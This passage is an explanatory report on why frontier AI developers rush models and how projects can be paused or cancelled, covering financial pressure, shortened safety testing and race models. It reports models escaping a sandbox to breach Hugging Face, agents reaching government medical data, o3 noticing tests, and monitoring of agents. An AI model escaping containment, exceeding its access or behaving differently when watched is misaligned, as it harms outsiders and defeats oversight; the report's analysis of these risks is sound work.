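# Incentives for safety over speed in AI development, and how unsafe projects can be allowed to fail

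## How a model reaches release, and what it means to stop one

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer earns most of its money once customers can use a model, and it competes with rivals building similar ones. If the model proves unsafe, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in deciding to build or release it. Work on incentives for safety over speed is about changing that balance through pay, contracts, agreements between rivals, insurance or law. It also covers how a company can let a project fail, which means ending it and writing off the money when the company's own tests show that continuing is unsafe.

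In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer will hold it back at a sign of trouble, by choice or because a rule requires it. It is hard to count on people to do so willingly when they would lose their bonus, their standing or their lead over a competitor. The practical question is how to make the cautious choice the one that benefits the people who make it.

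### From budget to release

A model starts as a budget decision. Executives decide how many chips the next training run will get and for how long, and by then they have usually promised much of the money. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments by July 2026, according to a report in The Information cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its share sale, put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Dropping a model at this point is easy in the sense that no dangerous system exists yet, but the developer still has to pay for the hardware and will want to run something on those chips.

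The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, code and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A team that halts the run can therefore resume it later from the last checkpoint.

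Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training then shapes it for use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the results that developers want. At this stage the model may have tools and run code it has written. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal deployments in the company's highest-risk class of work, because both can combine an advanced model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Models can also start learning to use tools before post-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open-source models whose training included data from agentic tasks (long jobs that a model carries out in many steps) in a middle stage, straight after pre-training.

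Safety evaluation tests the model for dangerous abilities and misbehavior. Diagrams tend to place it between training and release, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a released model may show no visible trace of behavior that testers could have detected halfway through training. It cites a measurement from OpenAI's o3 model, in which the rate of remarks about possibly being in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so a decision based only on the last round of tests relies on the weakest evidence. Developers can also stop a project at a checkpoint during training, if someone is examining the model at that stage.

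A developer's own staff and systems use a model before customers do. Apollo Research (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, defines this internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that GPT-4 spent roughly six months inside OpenAI before its launch. They think the period has since shortened, but the evidence is thin. For GPT-5, the public record shows only that outside testers had access for three weeks, and OpenAI may have used the model for longer.

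Developers release models in one of two ways. In a closed-weight release, the model stays on the developer's computers and customers send requests to it. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run them. Companies have become more open about how they make release decisions, but they have told the public far less about how they make the earlier decision to deploy a model internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) relays a suggestion from some researchers that formal procedures for that earlier decision may be largely absent. If so, companies apply their strictest controls only after the model has already been in internal use for weeks.

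### Five ways to stop

News reports use "pause" for almost any slowdown. The different kinds of stop are worth distinguishing because they vary in what the developer loses and how much of the model remains.

| Kind of stop | What the developer does | What it loses | What it keeps or can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Moves a planned training run or release to a later date | Time, and perhaps its lead | Nearly everything else; staff and chips can do other work |
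| Pause | Halts work under way, intending to resume when conditions are met | Time, plus the cost of idle people and machines | The run itself, from the last checkpoint |
| Cancellation | Ends a project or planned release for good | The expected revenue, and the training cost if it also gives up the model | Code, data and lessons; often the model too |
| Restricted release | Offers the model only to chosen customers | Revenue from everyone else | Some income and feedback, and the option to widen access |
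| Withdrawal after release | Takes a model out of service | Revenue, and the goodwill of customers who built on it | Control of the model, provided the weights never left the company |

By these definitions, Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to move the start of pre-training from November to January was a delay, although Nolan (2026) reported it under the title *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 was a pause.

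Cancellation is the least definite of the five, because cancelling a release doesn't delete the model. The company's engineers can still use it to write code or to produce training data for the next model. The company can also train a smaller model on its outputs (distillation) and sell that instead. Cancelling a release therefore costs less than it sounds from outside, since the developer recovers part of what it spent, but it also offers less protection. Anyone judging such an announcement needs to know what happens to the weights.

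Developers may withhold a model for reasons other than safety. Delaney and colleagues expect that developers may grow reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because a release would help their competitors. To outsiders, this looks the same as a safety decision.

Restricted release falls between full release and stopping a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, to a small set of cybersecurity partners, and said it did not plan to offer it for general sale. Anthropic restricted the model because broad access would be dangerous, and narrow access does reduce that danger. But Anthropic's own staff had had access to an early version since late February, and restricting customers' access did not reduce the risks from internal use.

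A developer can withdraw a model after release only if its weights are closed, by switching off the service that runs it. It cannot recall copies of open weights that other people have downloaded, so its last chance to stop an open-weight model is before release.

### Costs that fall on someone else

In economics, an externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a driver deciding whether to join a crowded highway considers the twenty minutes they will spend in slow traffic. Their car will also delay a thousand other people by two seconds each, or about 33 minutes in total. The driver means no harm, but doesn't consider that delay when deciding.

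An AI developer can be in the same position with larger sums. Suppose that releasing a model now, without three more months of testing, is worth $200 million to the developer, and that it carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $50 billion in all. The expected harm is $500 million. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, and the early release looks like a gain of $150 million. For everyone taken together it is a loss of $300 million. In general terms, with *b* for the developer's benefit, *p* for the probability of the accident, *H* for the total harm and *s* for the share the developer bears, early release pays the developer whenever *b* is greater than *s* × *p* × *H*. It does more harm than that benefit is worth whenever *b* is less than *p* × *H*. The trouble lies in the range where both hold. (These figures are invented, and they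 leave out what customers gain from having the model sooner, over and above what they pay. Counting that gain would narrow the range, and for a fairly safe model it could close it.)

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with their safeguards deliberately lowered, got out of their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had taken no part in the decision to run the test, and had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. The incident also hurt OpenAI, which wrote afterwards that tightening its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". So *s* was above zero here, as it usually will be, but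 the incentive problem exists whenever *s* is well below one.

### Why the release gate comes too late

One of the models in that incident was a pre-release model. The harm happened during a test, so no decision about release would have prevented it. On-call staff had a chance to stop weeks earlier, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents, but they judged that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

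Eighteen months earlier, the research group METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. Delaney and colleagues explain why internal use is risky. A developer's newest model is usually more capable than anything the public has, and few outsiders ever examine it. It often has access to training infrastructure, security controls and the model weights, and some staff work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also lists internal tasks that shape a developer's later systems, such as generating training data, running evaluations and doing safety research. A model that does these jobs badly or deceptively can pass its faults on to its successor before either is released.

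OpenAI's published safety framework partly reflects this by requiring safeguards during development for models in its top risk category, whether or not it plans to release them. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model was in that category, it paused the internal work that did not meet its stricter security controls, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

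Some critics go further and argue that delaying only the public release may be a mistake. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that it widens the gap between what companies have and what society has seen, leaving everyone else less able to understand the technology and react. The argument is strong where the main danger is that a model speeds up AI research inside the company, since delaying the public release doesn't reduce that danger. It is much weaker where the danger is misuse by customers. A model that finds software flaws does more damage with a million users than with fifty, so delaying or restricting its release gives defenders more time to respond.

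### Who owns the developers

Those who fund a developer or control its votes can press for speed or accept delay. As of December 2026, the main developers differ a good deal in who funds them and who controls their votes.

Anthropic closed its initial public offering on November 20, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion in total. The buyers got little say in the company, which has five classes of common stock and offered the public only one. Lichtenberg (2026) compares this arrangement with those at other founder-led companies in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its public mission.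 Outside shareholders can put pressure on the company mainly by selling their shares. They did not do so when Anthropic announced its training delay, and the shares rose roughly 7% at the opening.

OpenAI is still private and gets its money from large funding rounds. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) describes it as technically controlled by a nonprofit. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has put off its own listing to the first half of 2027 and lowered its latest fundraising targets after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

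Other developers belong to larger groups. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which can fund research with revenue from advertising and cloud computing. Meta builds its models in-house, and Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder votes. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In such groups, a late model may also delay a search engine, a phone feature or a cloud contract, and the managers of those products have a say. China's developers are just as varied. Alibaba is a listed group, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, began as a venture-funded start-up.

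A private company has no daily share price to worry about, but it has to persuade investors again at every funding round, and some of those investors also profit from training runs. Nvidia and Amazon both joined OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026. Nvidia sells the chips used to train frontier models and Amazon rents out the data centers, so both earn more when the next training run is large and starts on time.

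## Where the pressure to release early comes from

One way to find the pressure inside a company is to imagine its safety team asking for three more months before a planned release. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) sketches such a scene. The company has promised customers delivery and reserved the computing capacity, the sales staff want the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's results. One can then ask what each of these people would lose by waiting and which decision they can influence.

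### Computing bills and the revenue to pay them

Finance chiefs feel the pressure early because developers commit to computing power well before they know how much of it customers will use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to cloud providers at $475 billion or more, much of which the company owes even if its customers use little. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. About 80% came from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, contracted revenue for services not yet delivered was about $10.8 billion, roughly 2% of the cloud commitments. Anthropic told investors that it has to increase revenue rapidly to meet those commitments. This need for revenue influences decisions about the size and timing of the next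 training run and when the resulting model goes on sale.

The pressure to release early comes more from bills due over the next few years than from this quarter's bills. Anthropic spent about $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving customers and on computing for research, and Mowshowitz put its October cash at $131 billion. At that rate of spending, it could have paid for three months of computing without any revenue. A developer with less cash would find it harder to delay a release.

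### Investors and the stock listing

A listed company reports its results every quarter, so delaying a model from September to October can leave a visible gap in those results that the chief executive has to explain. This puts pressure on the release date and may also affect how openly the company talks about danger.

Anthropic went public as a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says that status could lead some investors to discount the shares. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. It also tells investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (using AI to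 build more capable AI). But a listing can also make a company more candid. The State of AI points out that management is legally liable for how it describes risks in a prospectus, so hiding a known risk is expensive.

Nine days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture while growing to more than 5,000 employees, citing three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September over safety concerns. A spokesperson responded that Anthropic had sought to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful, and that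 it remained true to its vision. A drift in culture is harder to verify than a shortened test, and former employees mostly know the company as it was before the listing. The critics in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026) only predict that public ownership will test the company's commitment to safety.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, while Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI's pause suggests that a coming listing does not simply make a developer hurry. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend partly on "market pressures".

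### Customers who switch to the best model

Sales and product managers feel pressure to release early, and it affects release dates. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had scored poorly on alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Such promises are easy to make, so revenue is better evidence. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considered that slow for Anthropic and linked it to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Some observers blamed seasonal demand instead, so the figure doesn't establish how quickly customers switch.

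Corporate buyers also had doubts about the expense. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Buyers who doubt the expense is worthwhile have little reason to stay with a developer whose model has fallen behind.

Short intervals between releases make testing seem harder to justify. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. By early September it was rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated critical for cybersecurity risk, as Fortune (2026) reported, and it planned to release the successor in October. At that pace, a three-month evaluation can last longer than the model would have remained the company's best.

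### Launch dates set before the tests

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-documented case of a launch date limiting the time for safety testing. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The testers had one week to apply a new protocol for catastrophic risks. They had prepared by holding dry runs, scheduling human evaluators in several cities and warning the company's safety advisers that there would be little time to study the results. They had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

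Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some of the safety team had felt pressured to speed up. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" and committed to allowing more time in future. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *AI Security Tax Incentive* that an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standard for harmful persuasion.

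*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes race dynamics, which push developers to deploy before they have tested enough, from corporate indifference, where a company accepts a known risk for profit. GPT-4o looks like a case of race dynamics, since even the dismayed employees expected the model to pass. The fixed launch date left them little time to investigate an unexpected result. The fallback model was a sensible response to this, because OpenAI would have launched it after a bad result instead of cancelling the event.

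In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while the testers of o3 had days. It also reports that OpenAI had promised to test for misuse with fine-tuned versions of its models (versions with extra training for a dangerous task) but had done so only for older, less capable ones, and that it had tested checkpoints instead of the finished models. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

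The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, because six months is roughly the whole time OpenAI had that model before launch. But outside testers described similar haste under their own names. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025. Two months later, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

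Since then OpenAI's record has been mixed. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk days after the Financial Times report. Testing of GPT-5 went better that summer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called its evaluation of the model "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. OpenAI went further when it decided to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. News of the decision came the day before the company's developer conference, about the worst time commercially to lose a product.

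### Computing power for safety work

A safety team needs chips as well as time, and it competes for those chips with the researchers building the next model. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in May 2024 that the company had never kept this promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that its budget had come nowhere near 20% and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget rounds.

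The promise was loosely worded. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller part of the company's total as OpenAI bought more. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years with most of it coming at the end. In April 2026 Tech Brew reported The New Yorker's finding that the team had received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That could have fit a promise that left most of the computing power until the end, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

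Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team, had both just resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would integrate the work more deeply into its research teams. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of chips worsened after Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had faced it from the start. Either way, the shortage arose in the quarterly allocation of chips, where the team needed an influential executive to argue for it.

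Two years later OpenAI published how much compute a different safeguard uses. After the Hugging Face incident, it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than updating its weights). Detectors check every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more compute. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

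If monitoring adds 20% to the computing that each unit of work needs, a lab with a fixed number of chips can do about 17% less of the monitored work. A rival that skips the monitoring keeps that capacity. Research managers face this tradeoff when they plan experiments, and it affects which work they choose to monitor. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and left some runs that used tools unmonitored.

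### Staff whose wealth is in shares

A delayed release can affect the savings of employees who own shares. Huxiu's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic, cites an estimate by the investment platform Hill.com that the company's stock market listing left about 600 employees with more than $100 million each in shares and created more than 5,000 millionaires. Much of that wealth moves with the share price. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and, by Nolan's account, closer to $1 trillion nine days later.

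Owning shares mostly affects whether employees speak up about problems. An engineer who reports a problem a week before launch may put colleagues' money at risk as well as their own. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said he had not known of the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its exit paperwork.

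Owning shares can also make people more careful, since an accident that ruined the company would ruin the shareholders too. Shareholders who have already sold a good part of their stake can afford to resign. Anthropic's seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares the day after the listing.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

Government officials feel this pressure most, and it affects whether they set rules that would slow down their own country's companies. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Developers can also feel the pressure directly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

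But developers' closest rivals are often in the same country. The people who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies. Jackson likewise names Google, SpaceXAI and Meta as the companies with the strongest reason to rush while OpenAI holds back. Keeping an American lead over China may be a reason to resist a rule that binds only American companies, but it is a much weaker reason for one of them to shorten its tests to beat another.

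### Does safety sell?

Some people doubt that this pressure is much of a problem, because customers prefer safe products and regulators punish dangerous ones. Anthropic has built a business on its reputation for caution, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. But its customers were also paying for models that are good at writing code, so we can't tell from revenue which of the two they valued.

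Buyers reward safety when they can see the harm and when it falls on them.

| Harm | Who bears it | What the buyer can see | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code, false answers or leaked company data | The customer | Often the damage itself, soon after buying | Strong |
| A criminal uses the model to attack someone else | The victim | Little, unless the attack makes the news | Weak |
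| A model escapes from an internal test | Outsiders | Only what the developer or the victim discloses | Weak, mostly through reputation |
| A rare catastrophe | Everyone | Nothing until it happens | None in advance |

The events of 2026 roughly fit this pattern. Mowshowitz's reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter include problems with how its Fable model retains data, which customers care about because it affects them, and how impressive OpenAI's Astra was. OpenAI had rated Astra critical for cybersecurity risk, but hacking mainly threatens people other than the buyer.

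A reputation for safety may help more in recruiting than in sales, since employees can see how a company behaves. Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation, according to The State of AI, and said after quitting that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Heidecke and several other senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Freedman argued that it would have lost even more researchers without its August pause.

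Regulators can likewise only punish what they find out about. OpenAI promised the White House rigorous testing, then less than a year later squeezed the GPT-4o tests into a week, and the public learned of it from anonymous staff. When OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data in 2026, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials, Jackson writes. European law now requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, which gives a regulator something to check, but a rule that only requires a test doesn't set how long a company must spend on it.

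### Signs of pressure

Some of these signs are visible only to insiders, while others appear in published documents.

- The company books the launch event, the advertising or a customer's delivery date before the testers have said how long they need. GPT-4o's party invitations are the model case. A tested fallback makes a fixed date much less worrying.
- Testers work on an early checkpoint, or get the final model only days before release. Outsiders can often find this in the reports that developers publish with a model and in statements by groups such as METR. A short test can be thorough if much of it is automated, so it helps to ask what the company would have done had the model failed on the last day.
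- A safety team's budget is a percentage of an undefined total. Insiders can compare the chips it asked for with the chips it got in each quarter.
- Nobody has worked out what a delay would cost. Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model one of 90 days, including its effect on cash, customers and pay. If the answer is a financial crisis, the company can't really afford to use its own safeguards.
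- Managers overrule a safety objection first and write down their reasons after the release.
- The company loosens a safety standard shortly before releasing a model that would have failed it. Rewriting a framework isn't suspicious in itself, and OpenAI did so in 2026 while also adding safeguards. Comparing the old and new versions line by line shows which tests or limits have gone.
- Several senior safety staff leave within a few months, particularly if their contracts punish them for explaining why. People also leave for better jobs, so this means more when those who go describe the same refused request or shortened test.

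## What models of an AI race predict, and what experiments find

OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o in spring 2024 shows a developer hurrying, but we can't tell how much of the hurry came from competition because we can't observe the same period without OpenAI's rivals. Economists study this question with race models, which are sets of equations in which a few competitors choose between speed and safety according to what each stands to gain. Other researchers have paid people to play such a race as a game. Race models can show which conditions are enough to make sensible competitors run large risks, but there is less evidence on whether real developers face those conditions.

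### Giving up safety for a better chance of winning

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model needs only a few quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- *s* is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
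- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its skill *c* minus its level of precautions *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Skill mostly decides who wins when µ is large, but when µ is small the teams are close in skill and a team can win by dropping precautions.

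Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Both start at complete safety, and one considers lowering its safety level from 1 to 0.99. This would raise its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. Since a win is worth 1, its expected payoff would rise by the same amount. But it would also face a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its precautions, and the other team does the same for the same reason.

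As precautions fall, winning becomes worth less, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The gain from a further cut therefore shrinks, while the loss stays at 0.005. The two are equal at *s* = 0.75, so the teams stop cutting there. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 25%, and neither team has gained anything, since each still wins half the time. Both would be better off if both chose complete safety, but neither can bring that about alone.

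In general, the teams settle at a safety level of *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), capped at 1 (complete safety). Adding teams raises the risk because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, but a small cut in precautions improves its odds of winning as much as it did with two. Safety falls to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. At *e* = 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and five run a 40% risk of disaster.

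### What competitors know about each other

One might expect well-informed teams to behave more sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. With *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5 again, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

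A team that learns it is weak risks little by cutting precautions, because it probably won't win and so probably won't cause the disaster. Stronger teams expect this and cut their own precautions too. With two teams and these numbers, even a team with the highest possible capability takes only as much care as every team did when none knew its own capability.

When all capabilities are public, the leading team can be more careful the further it is ahead of the runner-up. Suppose its lead is 0.3. If it set its safety at 0.4, the runner-up could win by dropping its own to just under 0.1. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up can't gain by undercutting it.

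Neither result holds in every version of the model. If skill matters greatly (µ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, with a 0.5% chance of disaster against 1.3%. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against four others. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu) finds that public information is less risky than private information unless a small advantage almost decides who wins. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, which can outweigh the danger from teams that learn they are close.

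### The prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separately quantifies two of a developer's reasons to hurry: competition with rivals and the externality.

The scenario covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each have computing power that doubles every six months. They divide it among serving customers, capability research (making AI stronger) and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

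The model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't occurred already. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, but the chance of catastrophe is slightly lower, at 11%, because a catastrophe can happen only once. For any cumulative hazard *H*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718. Over a full-speed takeoff period, *H* is 1.39, so the developers have a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 75% chance of causing one.

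Some of the hazard comes from using a powerful AI, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and its findings stay useful. A year of research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A delay therefore lets developers reach the dangerous stages with more knowledge, but also adds months of exposure to the hazard. Timing matters a lot because, at full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which developers cross in the last three months.

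A catastrophe at any one of the three developers ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, each ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth three times as much as that business. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

Gan then asks how much hazard a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it:

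1. Under a common rule, all three slow down together. Somebody still wins the prize, so for the group the only cost of waiting is that the money comes later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. They accept any month of delay that lowers cumulative hazard by more than that.
2. A developer that waits alone loses the same 0.25% and also gives up some of its chance at the prize, worth another 2.5%. Waiting costs it 2.75% a month.
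3. The month it waits makes all three developers safer, but it counts only the benefit to itself, a third of the total. The delay must therefore remove three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the developer accepts it.

So a racing developer refuses any month of delay that removes less than 8.3% of the hazard, while the group would accept one that removes 0.3%. The table below shows the results. The rivals' 20 months in the last row come from putting their research share into Gan's formula.

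| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One developer keeps to 0.06% and two race | 35% for each rival | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |

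If every developer also used 25% of its computing power for safety research, the risk under a common limit on speed would fall slightly further, to 4.1%. Without the limit, the same share for safety would leave the risk at 53.6%, because developers would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

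The scenario is illustrative, and the racing row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose the 50% share. The model adds the comparison with the other rows. Even that comparison depends on computing power doubling every six months for almost six years, a roughly 3,000-fold increase, while developers use nearly all of it to serve customers. The 12-month row is more useful for judging policies a government might adopt soon, and in that row the risk falls by 28 percentage points instead of 69.

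How much each of the two reasons to hurry adds to the risk depends on which one we remove first. If speed no longer affects the prize, the risk drops from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under a common rule. If we first make each developer count all the danger it creates, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two reasons multiply each other, because a developer that counts a third of the danger in effect gives three times the weight to every advantage of speed, including the prize. The contest accounts for 65% of the reduction when averaged over both orders. That average falls to 44% if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, so someone who thinks AI is less dangerous should attribute more of the risk to the danger that developers don't count.

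The common rule in this model is also the best one for the developers. It doesn't account for what customers lose by waiting or the harm a catastrophe does to everyone else, so the externality between developers is only part of the one the public faces.

### When one developer slows down alone

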